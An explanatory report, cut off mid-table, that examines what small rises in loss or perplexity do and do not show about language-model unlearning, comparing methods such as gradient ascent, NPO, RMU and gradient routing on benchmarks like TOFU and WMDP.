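# What a small change in loss or perplexity shows about unlearning, forgetting and backdoor removal

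## What do loss and perplexity measure when a model is said to have unlearned something?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a language model, which predicts text one piece at a time, this may be a private person's details, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. Retraining a large model without the unwanted text costs too much, so researchers adjust its existing weights (the numbers learned in training) and then test whether the content is gone.

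One common test of unlearning measures how well the model still predicts the text it was meant to forget. If its predictions have got worse, researchers often take that as evidence that the knowledge has weakened or disappeared. They reason similarly when a model trained on a new task gets worse at predicting an old one, and when they try to remove a backdoor, a behaviour that someone planted in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. How far a change in loss or perplexity supports these inferences, especially if the change is small, depends on what loss and perplexity measure.

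### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a known answer of n tokens, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to each correct token, takes natural logarithms, averages them and flips the sign:

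loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The unit is the nat, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The loss is 0.60 nats and the perplexity is 1.83. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, while a model that assigned equal probability to each of 50 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 50.

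The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the model never has to produce the answer by itself. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so if that probability drops, the loss rises by the same amount whether the probability moved to nonsense or to a synonym.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by the same factor whatever its starting value. The last column of the table below gives the corresponding change in the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

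| Rise in loss | Perplexity | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nat | up 5.1% | down 4.9% |
| 0.1 nat | up 10.5% | down 9.5% |
| 0.5 nat | up 65% | down 39% |
| 1.0 nat | 2.7 times as high | down 63% |

A token's loss rises by about 0.1 nat when its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45. In this report, a "modest" rise means one of up to about 0.2 nat, which increases perplexity by a little over 20%.

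Papers also report the same measurement under other names. Some give the n-th root of the answer's probability, to adjust for the answer's length. This equals e^−loss, the reciprocal of perplexity (0.55 in the example above). Others use base-2 logarithms, as *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does when it lists perplexity among its unlearning metrics. The loss is then in bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the perplexity is unchanged.

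### Four methods, two of which train on the test

An unlearning experiment starts with two collections of text or questions. The forget set contains what the model should forget, and the retain set contains material on which it should perform as before. The base model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model afterward. Ideally, the experiment also includes a retrained model, trained from scratch without the forget set, as the standard of comparison.

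Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. Its objective has no natural stopping point. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and say they often damage unrelated abilities.

Gradient difference adds a second term to limit that damage. The first term pushes the loss up on the forget set, while the second pushes it down on the retain set. The experimenter chooses a weight to balance the two.

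Both methods optimise the same number that researchers later report as evidence of unlearning. A higher loss on the forget set after gradient ascent is therefore expected, and it shows that the optimisation worked.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, borrows from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. As *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) sets it out, the method drops the preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one. If r is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the base model, NPO minimises the average of

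(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. Differentiating this gives gradient ascent with a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β) on each example. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so the method eases off on examples it has already pushed down. With β at 0.1 and an answer of 20 tokens, a rise of 1 nat in loss cuts the weight to about 0.24. Since r is itself just e raised to minus n times the rise in loss, NPO is not independent of the measure either.

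Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), where an early version is called CUT. RMU pushes the activations along a chosen direction on hazardous text and keeps the model close to the original on harmless text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the disturbance as confined to a small window of layers. RMU does not directly target the output probabilities, so any rise in forget-set loss is a by-product, which makes it somewhat less circular as evidence of unlearning.

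### Invented authors and hazardous questions

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. The first is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. *TOFU* trained existing language models further on these 4,000 pairs and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Nobody had written about these invented people before, so the models' knowledge of them must come from the pairs. Experimenters can also make the comparison model with little compute, by repeating only the last stage of training without the authors in the forget set.

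Maini and colleagues considered the perplexity of the reference answer an incomplete measure, because a fact can be worded in many ways. They instead compute a truth ratio for each question by dividing the average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers by that of a paraphrase of the right answer. They then measure forgetting with a statistical test of whether these ratios have the same distribution as those of a model that never saw the forget set.

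When there is only one wrong answer, the logarithm of the truth ratio is the loss on the right answer minus the loss on the wrong one. So if unlearning raises the loss on every answer, right or wrong, by 0.1 nat, perplexity rises by 10.5%, but the truth ratio, and with it the model's preference for the right answer, stays the same.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. The score is accuracy, and random guessing gives 25%. WMDP does not list training documents to delete, so it does not define what a model retrained without them would be.

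### A forgetting score and a fluency score with the same name

Answer probability remains a standard measure of forgetting. *LLM Unlearning With LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists probability and perplexity among the common measures and reports probability for two TOFU cases on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

In one case, the question asks which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, usually writes in. NPO cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Loss therefore rose from 0.02 to 2.8 nats and perplexity from 1.02 to nearly 17, about fourteen times the largest rise that would count as modest. Yet the unlearned model replied that she mainly writes in English, which is correct. The paper's explanation is that probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one wording raises that of others, most likely paraphrases. In the other case,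 a model after gradient ascent repeated the word "always" and had a probability score of 0.00. These two examples were picked to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that the answer probability can be very low both when a model still gives the correct fact and when it can no longer give a coherent answer.

Some papers report a perplexity that measures something else. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to text that the unlearned model itself generates, so a low value means that the model gave high probability to its own output. The paper uses this value as a sign of language quality and treats lower as better. On TOFU questions from the forget set, the original model scored 17.00 and the gradient-ascent model scored 2.84. The gradient-ascent model's output had collapsed into repetition, which is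 easy to predict, and a GPT-4o judge rated its fluency at 1.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the perplexity were read as a forgetting score, the drop would wrongly suggest that the model had learned the answers better.

So a perplexity figure can't be interpreted without knowing whether it was measured on a fixed text or on text the model generated. From here on, loss and perplexity refer to a fixed text, such as the reference answers in the forget set, unless the context makes clear that the text is generated.

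### Three claims that lean on one number

Researchers use a rise in forget-set loss to support three claims of quite different strength. The weakest, suppression, is that the model no longer produces the knowledge in ordinary use, though its weights may still hold it. Removal is the claim that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so restoring it would require teaching the model from an outside source. Equivalence is the claim that the model is now like one that never trained on the forget set.

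Loss measures suppression most directly, and even then only for the wording and prompt the tester chose, as the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa shows. The WMDP paper aims at removal. It argues that an unlearned model stays safe even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse) because the model no longer has the knowledge. To support this, Li, Pan and colleagues used benchmark scores and also tried to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts and with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from the activations. They reported that both failed. A tester can also check the claim through relearning, which means briefly training the unlearned model further to see whether the knowledge returns.

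Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the fullest recent statement of equivalence in *Position*, which argues that language-model research overuses the term "machine unlearning". Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D except F. They would reserve the term for matching, exactly or approximately, the result of training on R. Training involves chance, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has that same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. The distance may compare weights or behaviour.

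By this standard, the target is the retrained model's loss. That model may still answer a question from the forget set because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, or it may get part of the answer by sensible guessing. A higher loss is therefore not automatically better, and an unlearned model whose loss is much higher than the retrained model's has overshot the target.

Equivalence to a model never trained on the data also involves more than the forgotten text. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to unlearn them. The model might fail on all of those problems and still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on the solutions. Even a very high loss on the solutions would not rule this out.

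They classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods that suppress output likelihood, and RMU-style methods as ones that obfuscate internal representations. They say none of these methods guarantees equivalence to a retrained model. WMDP also measures suppressed capability. TOFU does compare against a retrained model, but they point out that several later papers use TOFU without that comparison.

One reasonable objection is that a model that reliably withholds private data may be good enough if the danger is that users will see it. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only aim is to control outputs, but not when the law requires removing the data's influence or when someone may modify the model later. Another objection is that the usage of "unlearning" is probably too settled to change, and they treat qualifiers such as "data unlearning" as a workable compromise. A more serious objection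 is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a frontier model to check a deletion. They reply that researchers should then name a substitute, such as the last checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, and state what it fails to capture. Otherwise, researchers should claim only that the model does not disclose the content.

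## How can average loss change a little while knowledge changes a lot, or not at all?

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and a fact usually occupies only a few of those tokens. The same small rise in loss can therefore come from a model that has stopped stating the fact or from one that still states it every time.

### The same rise from different tokens

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token, and so a perplexity of 7.39, on a 200-token passage. Four of the tokens carry the fact to be forgotten, and the model has memorised them well enough to give each a probability of 0.9. Those four tokens contribute only 0.42 nats to the passage's total loss of 400, or about 0.1%. Nearly all the rest comes from ordinary wording that is hard to predict exactly.

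Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of each of the four fact tokens from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on each token rises by ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 nats, so the total loss rises by 18 nats and the average over all 200 tokens rises by 18/200 = 0.09 nats. Perplexity rises by 9.4%. At each of the four positions, other tokens now have 99% of the probability, so the model will almost certainly write something else.

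Now suppose unlearning multiplies the probability of every correct token by 0.914. Average loss also rises by 0.09 (−ln 0.914), so perplexity goes up by the same 9.4%. The probability of a fact token falls from 0.90 to 0.82, but that token is still by far the most likely choice.

Finally, suppose training pushes the probability of two of the fact tokens down to one in a hundred million, as gradient ascent can, and leaves the other 198 tokens in the passage unchanged. The loss on each of the two rises by 18.3 nats, which raises the average by 0.18 and perplexity by 20%. This is the largest rise of the three cases, though it involves the fewest tokens. Most of it makes almost no difference to the output, because a token with probability 0.01 is already very unlikely to appear, and lowering it from there to one in a hundred million accounts for 13.8 of the 18.3 nats.

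| What changed | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the fact tokens | Chance of sampling all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.9 each | 66% |
| Four fact tokens collapse | 2.09 | 8.08 | 0.01 each | 1 in 100 million |
| Every token slips a little | 2.09 | 8.08 | 0.82 each | 46% |
| Two fact tokens go to almost zero | 2.18 | 8.87 | two at 0.9, two at 0.00000001 | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |

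The last column assumes that the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, given the correct preceding text. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Under greedy decoding, the model that became slightly less sure of everything still produces all four fact tokens. The output changes only when another token becomes more likely than the correct one, so the correct token's probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.55 without changing the output.

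Averaging dilutes a change in a few tokens more when the text is longer. If k tokens out of n change, the average loss rises by k/n times the average rise on those k tokens. The collapse of the same four tokens would add 0.009 nat to the average loss in a 2,000-token document, but 0.9 nat in a 20-token answer. Average loss is therefore safer to interpret for short answers, though a small rise can still hide a large change in one token. A rise of 0.2 nat in the average over 20 tokens is 4 nats in total, which is enough to take a single token's probability from 0.9 to below 0.02.

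The position of the changed token matters too, because the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. Training might make the model open with an apology and change nothing else. If the probability of the first token in the 200-token passage falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.02 nat and the model never reaches the fact in ordinary use. But anyone who types the opening words of the passage gets the rest. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle both images and text. After NPO, they could still produce the key words of a forgotten answer when the prompt included the words before them. Gradient ascent instead suppressed ordinary words that the model needed to answer properly.

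### Which words carry the fact?

One TOFU question is about the genre in which an invented author mostly wrote. The reference answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Only the last two words answer the question. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, call such words informative and the other words structural, because the others either repeat the question or supply grammar. A model that has forgotten the genre should still predict most of this sentence. If its loss rose evenly over all twelve words, it would have kept too much of the fact and lost some of its ability to write the sentence.

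An obvious remedy is to compute the loss only on the informative tokens, though these are hard to identify. Koh and colleagues compare unlearned models with retrained ones by the probability of those tokens. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, mask all the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. A large change suggests that the token depends on the relevant knowledge. They combine this score with the model's uncertainty at that position, giving the masking score a weight of 0.7. They designed the method to choose which tokens to train on, but a tester could use it to choose which tokens to score. One weakness is that TOFU answers often repeat the author's name before stating the fact, so the model can still use the name to predict the fact even when the name is masked in the question.

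Koh and colleagues score tokens by uncertainty alone, because they assume that a word like "the" has few plausible alternatives in its place and a name has many. They checked several automatic scores against existing annotations of the important words in TOFU answers. Their score separated informative from structural tokens better than the others did. The best score based only on the probability of the correct token had an area under the curve of 0.66, which means that it ranked a random informative token above a random structural one about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) ran a similar comparison with other annotations and reached 0.75 with a score they trained during unlearning. These scores are useful for training, but they make too many mistakes to replace annotated answers in a test.

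There is some direct evidence that unlearning affects some tokens more than others. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) compares the loss on nouns before and after a single gradient-ascent update. Loss rose more on proper nouns, which usually name the person or thing, than on common nouns, which often state facts about them. The average loss over both could therefore rise mainly because the model gives a person's name a lower probability, while its prediction of their profession barely changes.

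*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tracks individual tokens in LLaDA-8B. This model fills in masked tokens instead of working from left to right, so the paper measures the probability of the correct token at each masked position. Across 7,211 positions in TOFU's forget set, the mean probability fell by about a third, from 0.960 before unlearning to 0.633 after four passes through the data. But 46.3% of positions were still above 0.9, so the others must have averaged between 0.32 and 0.40. The mean alone could not have shown that few tokens were near it. After nine passes, 35.5% of positions were still above 0.9. Some of those positions presumably hold words that a retrained model would predict just as confidently, so the figure is not a count of surviving facts.

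### The same fact in other words

Even a perfect list of fact tokens covers only one wording of a fact. Yüce and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with gradient ascent on only the annotated fact tokens in TOFU answers. They then asked it reworded questions and had GPT-5.4-mini score how much of the forgotten content its replies contained. The worst-case score fell by only 47.4%.

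Yüce and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same tokens with a different forget loss, p^β × ln p, where p is the token's probability and β is a setting. This loss has a minimum at p = e^(−1/β), so training moves p toward that value instead of lowering it indefinitely. The judge's score fell by 90.2% this time, so choosing the right tokens was not enough by itself to stop the model from giving the fact. The comparison doesn't show exactly why, since the two losses also differ in how strongly they can be applied before they damage other abilities. Yüce and colleagues also ran each final evaluation only once.

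Li and colleagues examined where probability goes when unlearning suppresses an answer. To see whether the reworded answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language was typical, they collected many answers from the original model and sorted them into bands by probability. A judge model rated the most likely band closest in meaning to the forgotten answers. Answers from the NPO model were almost as close as that top band, and closer than answers from a retrained model. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the top band more likely while suppressing the reference answer. This effect faded as gradient ascent later wrecked the model, but it persisted under NPO.

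A model can also fail the other way round, reciting the original answer word for word while a score based on paraphrases improves.

### A forget-quality score that improved while the answers stayed

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found such a case with forget quality, TOFU's main forgetting score. A truth ratio compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. Forget quality uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model.

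The test compares the two models' cumulative curves, which show the share of truth ratios below each value, and finds the largest vertical gap between them. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the p-value. A score of 0 means the test found no difference, and the usual threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to −1.3.

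A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. A gap of 0.3 gives a forget quality of about −1.3 with 40 questions and about −15.6 with 400. Scores for TOFU's smallest forget set (40 questions) are therefore not comparable with scores for its largest (400 questions).

Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and then used gradient ascent to unlearn the smallest forget set, TOFU-1%. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 when measured with paraphrases of the right answers, but it was −31.05 when measured with the original answers, which the unlearning had trained on. This was because the unlearned and retrained models had similar losses on the paraphrases, but the unlearned model's loss on the original answers was still close to zero. The unlearned model also reproduced original answers word for word. Asked about the parents of an author named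 Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it replied that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

This is weaker evidence against forget quality than it first appears, because −5.03 is still a failing score. It corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 107,000, so the unlearned model was still easy to distinguish from the retrained one with this test. But it would be wrong to treat the improvement in the score as a measure of how much the model had forgotten.

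The value of −31.05 also needs some caution, because an exact test on two sets of 40 values cannot give a result below about −22.7, even if the sets do not overlap. The figure must come from more than one value per question or from another form of the test. The low losses and the recited answers are better evidence, and neither depends on the statistic.

In this case, plain loss on the original answers would have revealed the failure. Low loss on an arbitrary invented sentence is good evidence that the model still remembers it, because a model that had never seen the sentence would be very unlikely to predict it so well.

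Cho and colleagues propose a measure, FADE, that avoids fixed answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, and have both models score all of them:

FADE = average of (ln p_retrained − ln p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of (ln p_unlearned − ln p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

Two identical models would have a FADE score of 0. Retrained models that differ only in their random seeds score slightly higher, and none of the five unlearning methods Cho and colleagues tried scored that low. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE grew as unlearning went on. One method, inverted hinge loss, came close to a perfect forget quality on TOFU's largest forget set, but the resulting model repeated the word "the" when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father.

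FADE measures how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one. A high value is good evidence that the two aren't equivalent, but it can't show that the unlearned model retains the knowledge, because a model that can only repeat one word can also score high. FADE also requires a retrained model, which few testers can produce outside benchmarks like TOFU.

### Text derived from the forget set

People who want to remove a novel or knowledge about biological weapons from a model care about more than the exact sentences in the forget set. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether common unlearning metrics support the same conclusion on related text outside the forget set.

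They generated the related text automatically. First they trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set. They then had the model continue a sentence from that set and rewrite the result over several rounds. Each round favoured wording that the further-trained copy found more likely. It also pushed the sentence away from the forget set in embedding space, where a sentence's position is the average of its final-layer activations. They kept a sentence only if it passed three checks:

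- The further training had raised its likelihood by more than it had for the lowest quarter of forget-set sentences.
- The original model found it at least as likely as the lowest quarter of forget-set sentences, which served as a check on fluency.
- Its average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set was more than 1.5 times the usual distance within that set.

Jia and colleagues used three models of seven or eight billion parameters and three forget sets, which were a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and the WMDP biology texts. They unlearned each forget set from each model with NPO and with RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. They computed seven metrics on each one. The first was likelihood, which is loss with the sign reversed. Three more came from tests of whether a text was in the training data. The last three measured whether an optimised prompt could bring a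 sentence back, whether partly reversing the unlearning could do so, and whether earlier layers still predicted the text.

For every model and metric, they compared 100 generated sentences with 100 from the forget set and divided the difference in mean scores by the pooled standard deviation. They counted any difference larger than 0.5 as an inconsistency, and found 77 in 126 comparisons (61.1%). In 68 of those 77, the generated sentences scored as less thoroughly unlearned.

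| Forget set | Differences above 0.5 | Generated text looks less unlearned | Generated text looks more unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 22 of 42 | 15 | 7 |

Plain likelihood gave inconsistent results for 12 of the 18 models, always in the direction of less unlearning. Its differences ranged from 0.05 to 2.13. The effect is strong for the novel and uneven elsewhere. Eight of the nine reversals come from one metric, which divides likelihood by how well the text compresses.

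Unlearning involves randomness, so Jia and colleagues repeated one experiment, NPO on the novel with Llama-3, using four random seeds. The gap appeared in every run and on every metric. They repeated only one of the 18 combinations, the one with the largest difference in likelihood.

The 61.1% also depends on how Jia and colleagues chose the sentences. In tests on Llama-3, they varied the distance requirement from 1 to 2 times the usual distance. Some of the differences nearly vanished at the lowest setting, and for most metrics the differences grew as the requirement became stricter. The researchers accept this because they were looking for counterexamples and did not claim to sample typical text.

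A more serious problem is that the researchers left out retrained models because of their cost, so nobody knows how likely these sentences would be under a model never trained on the forget set. A model with no knowledge of the novel could still assign a fairly high probability to a fluent fantasy sentence. When Jia and colleagues sorted the text by topic, 90% of the generated sentences fell into clusters made up mostly of sentences from the novel, which is evidence that the generated sentences are related to it. But a shared topic is weaker evidence of knowledge than a shared fact, and further training on a novel can make a sentence more likely just because its style is similar.

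The fault may also lie with the unlearning methods rather than the metrics. If NPO suppresses the exact sentences but not related ones, a metric that gives the two different scores is accurate. Jia and colleagues reply that when the goal is to remove knowledge, a metric should measure the worst case over related text too. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't make the likelihood figure wrong for the sentences measured. Jia and colleagues also exclude requests to delete exact records, such as someone's personal details, because derived text is not the target there.

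## How large a rise counts, and compared with what?

Damaging a network usually makes it worse at predicting every kind of text, so a rise in forget-set loss shows little unless the tester compares it with the rise on other text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which that comparison mattered more than the size of the rise.

### Deleting a model's virology units

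In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing lets the experimenter choose which weights an example can adjust by setting the gradients (the values that determine how each weight changes) to zero for all the others. If everything the model learns about a topic is stored in one small group of weights, deleting those weights after training should remove that knowledge.

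Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and picked 20 tokens connected with virology, among them "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". In the first eight layers, they confined what the model learned from these tokens to 80 units per layer, and after training they deleted those units. Loss on the WMDP biology texts, the forget set, rose by 1.687 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 5.4. Loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, rose slightly more, by 1.939 nats. The deletion had damaged the whole model, so the rise on the biology texts is not strong evidence by itself that the virology had gone.

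In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that a network comes to depend even on units that learn only from certain text, because those units' output still feeds into its other predictions during training. They call this co-adaptation. For a simplified two-layer network, they prove that deleting the unit that memorised an example does not produce the same network as training without that example. In their experiments, the damage from deletion grew as training went on. The loss just after a deletion therefore reflects both the lost knowledge and the disruption to the rest of the network, which had depended on the deleted units.

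Cloud and colleagues tried to separate the two. They first repaired the model with 32 steps of training on FineWeb-Edu. Then they trained it for 20 steps on two texts from the WMDP forget set, to see whether its knowledge of virology would come back, and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other texts from that set.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Rise after deletion | Rise after repair and retraining |
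|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 2.596 | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| WMDP biology without the 20 chosen tokens | 2.567 | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Subtracting the rise on ordinary text from the rise on the forget set leaves 0.150 nat, or about 16% in perplexity. This rise is modest, less than a tenth of the original 1.687, but it is better evidence because it excludes most of the general damage.

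Cloud and colleagues interpret the result as robust removal of virology capabilities. The rise on the forget set was nearly six times the rise on web text, and it remained after the model had trained on virology again. It also barely shrank when they left out the 20 chosen tokens, so the deletion had done more than make those words unlikely.

I would put less weight on it than they do.

The control text came from the same collection as the repair text, so it had direct help that the biology texts did not. Some of the 0.150 nat may be unrepaired damage to the model's ability to predict scientific prose, so loss on papers about an unrelated science would have been a fairer comparison. Two texts are also very little to relearn from. Above all, the comparison lacks a 0.7-billion-parameter model that never trained on virology, so we cannot tell whether 0.182 nat is most of the rise that complete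 removal would cause or a small part of it.

### Correcting for general damage

Subtraction assumes that general damage raises the loss on both kinds of text by the same amount, which is only roughly true. Still, correcting for general damage can change which method looks best. Cloud and colleagues also trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. After retraining on 64 of those stories, the gradient-routed model had a higher forget-set loss than a model treated with RMU. The difference disappeared once they corrected for the gradient-routed model's worse general performance.

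*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. One design it tested, DEMix, gives each subject its own module. With the relevant modules switched off, DEMix's loss on the forgotten subjects was as high as that of an ordinary model about a quarter of the way through training, by far the strongest forgetting in the experiment. But its loss on the text it was supposed to keep also matched that of an ordinary model about a quarter of the way through training. Ranked by forget-set loss alone, DEMix would have come first, even though it had learned badly in general.

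For memorised passages, it is also useful to compare the model's loss with its loss on similar text it has never seen. Ghosal and colleagues trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on data that included some repeated children's stories. They measured the gap between the loss on those stories and the loss on new stories of the same kind. If deleting the units meant to hold the memorised text closes the whole gap, the model predicts the repeated stories no better than new ones. Their method closed at least half of the gap.

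This gives the rise a scale with a natural end point, though only for memory of exact text. A model that knows biology also predicts new biology articles well, so a gap between old and new articles would be a poor measure of how much biology it knows. Ghosal and colleagues also leave tests against deliberate extraction to future work.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the virology experiment. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and compared those trained with a new form of gradient routing to those whose training data contained no biology articles.

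Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each block of the network. Training on articles labelled as biology can change only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switches off the reserved parts, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the experimenters set the reserved weights to zero.

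Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the training tokens, while the strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on the remaining subjects. The paper reports loss, averaged over three runs, on held-out articles about biology, the three related subjects, and general topics such as culture and history.

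Shilov and colleagues plotted biology loss against general loss throughout training and compared the methods at equal general loss, to allow for differences in general ability. SGTM had the higher biology loss at every point compared. The same was true when they used the related subjects instead of general topics.

SGTM could remove more biology than the weak filter, even though the weakly filtered model never saw an article labelled as biology. The labels applied to whole articles, and an article about a naturalist or a national park can contain plenty of biology, all of which the weak filter leaves in. SGTM can draw some of it into the reserved parts of the network, because once those parts specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to update them more than the rest. Better removal would therefore produce a higher loss than the weak filter's, but so would leftover damage from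 deleting the weights. Several of the paper's further measurements help to distinguish between these two causes.

### Checking for words that have merely become unlikely

Deleting weights can leave a model giving absurdly low probabilities to certain words wherever they appear. Loss then rises steeply although the model may still know when each word belongs. To remove this effect, Shilov and colleagues trained a logit bias for every model before measuring its loss. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the bias adds one fixed number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They trained these numbers to lower

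forget-set loss + 100 × retain-set loss

so that the bias could recover forget-set loss only if it did not harm the other text.

Suppose a model gives "enzyme" a probability of 0.9 where the word belongs, and a deletion then lowers that token's score by 8 everywhere. The probability falls to 0.003 and the token's loss rises from 0.1 to 5.8 nats. Adding 8 back restores the original prediction exactly. But if the model can no longer predict which sentences call for "enzyme", adding a fixed number won't help, because it raises the word's score in every sentence. The loss that remains after the correction is therefore better evidence of lost knowledge than the uncorrected loss. The correction is less useful against a method that disturbs the model only on hazardous text, since a fixed number can't undo a change that depends on context.

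Shilov and colleagues also looked at the whole distribution of token losses on the biology articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, but no long tail of extreme losses, so a handful of very badly predicted tokens can't have produced the result.

Genuine removal doesn't have to raise the loss on most tokens. Roland and colleagues used a related method, described below, and found that switching off a subject's module raised the loss mainly on a sparse set of words specific to the subject. The best guide to the pattern of increases to expect from removal is a model trained on filtered data, so it helps that Shilov and colleagues plotted the filtered models alongside SGTM.

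### Converting loss into training text

A loss in nats is hard to picture, so Shilov and colleagues converted some of theirs into an amount of text. They did this in a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the forget set and the largest model had 64 million parameters. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and measured how Spanish loss changed with the number of Spanish tokens seen. They could then use this curve to find how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match any other model's Spanish loss.

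One SGTM run left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million Spanish tokens trained the whole network with no masking. After the reserved weights were removed, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network. With data filtering, leakage would be 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

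The conversion is useful because it compares the model with others whose exposure to the forget set is known. But Shilov and colleagues used losses without the logit bias here to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. If deletion had made some Spanish words unlikely in every context, the loss would be too high and the estimate of 965,000 tokens too low.

### Converting loss into compute

Shilov and colleagues also asked how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. They trained four ordinary models on Wikipedia, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a power law for each type of test article:

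loss = α × C^(−β)

Here C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If an intervention multiplies the loss by k, training with the ordinary recipe would reach that higher loss with a fraction k^(−1/β) of the original compute. The compute penalty is the fraction saved, 1 − k^(−1/β).

The exponent β is typically small, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. If β is 0.05, for example, a 5% rise in loss leaves 1.05^(−20) = 0.38 of the compute, a penalty of 62%. With an initial loss of 3 nats, that rise is only 0.15 nat.

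| Rise in loss | Penalty if β = 0.03 | Penalty if β = 0.05 | Penalty if β = 0.10 |
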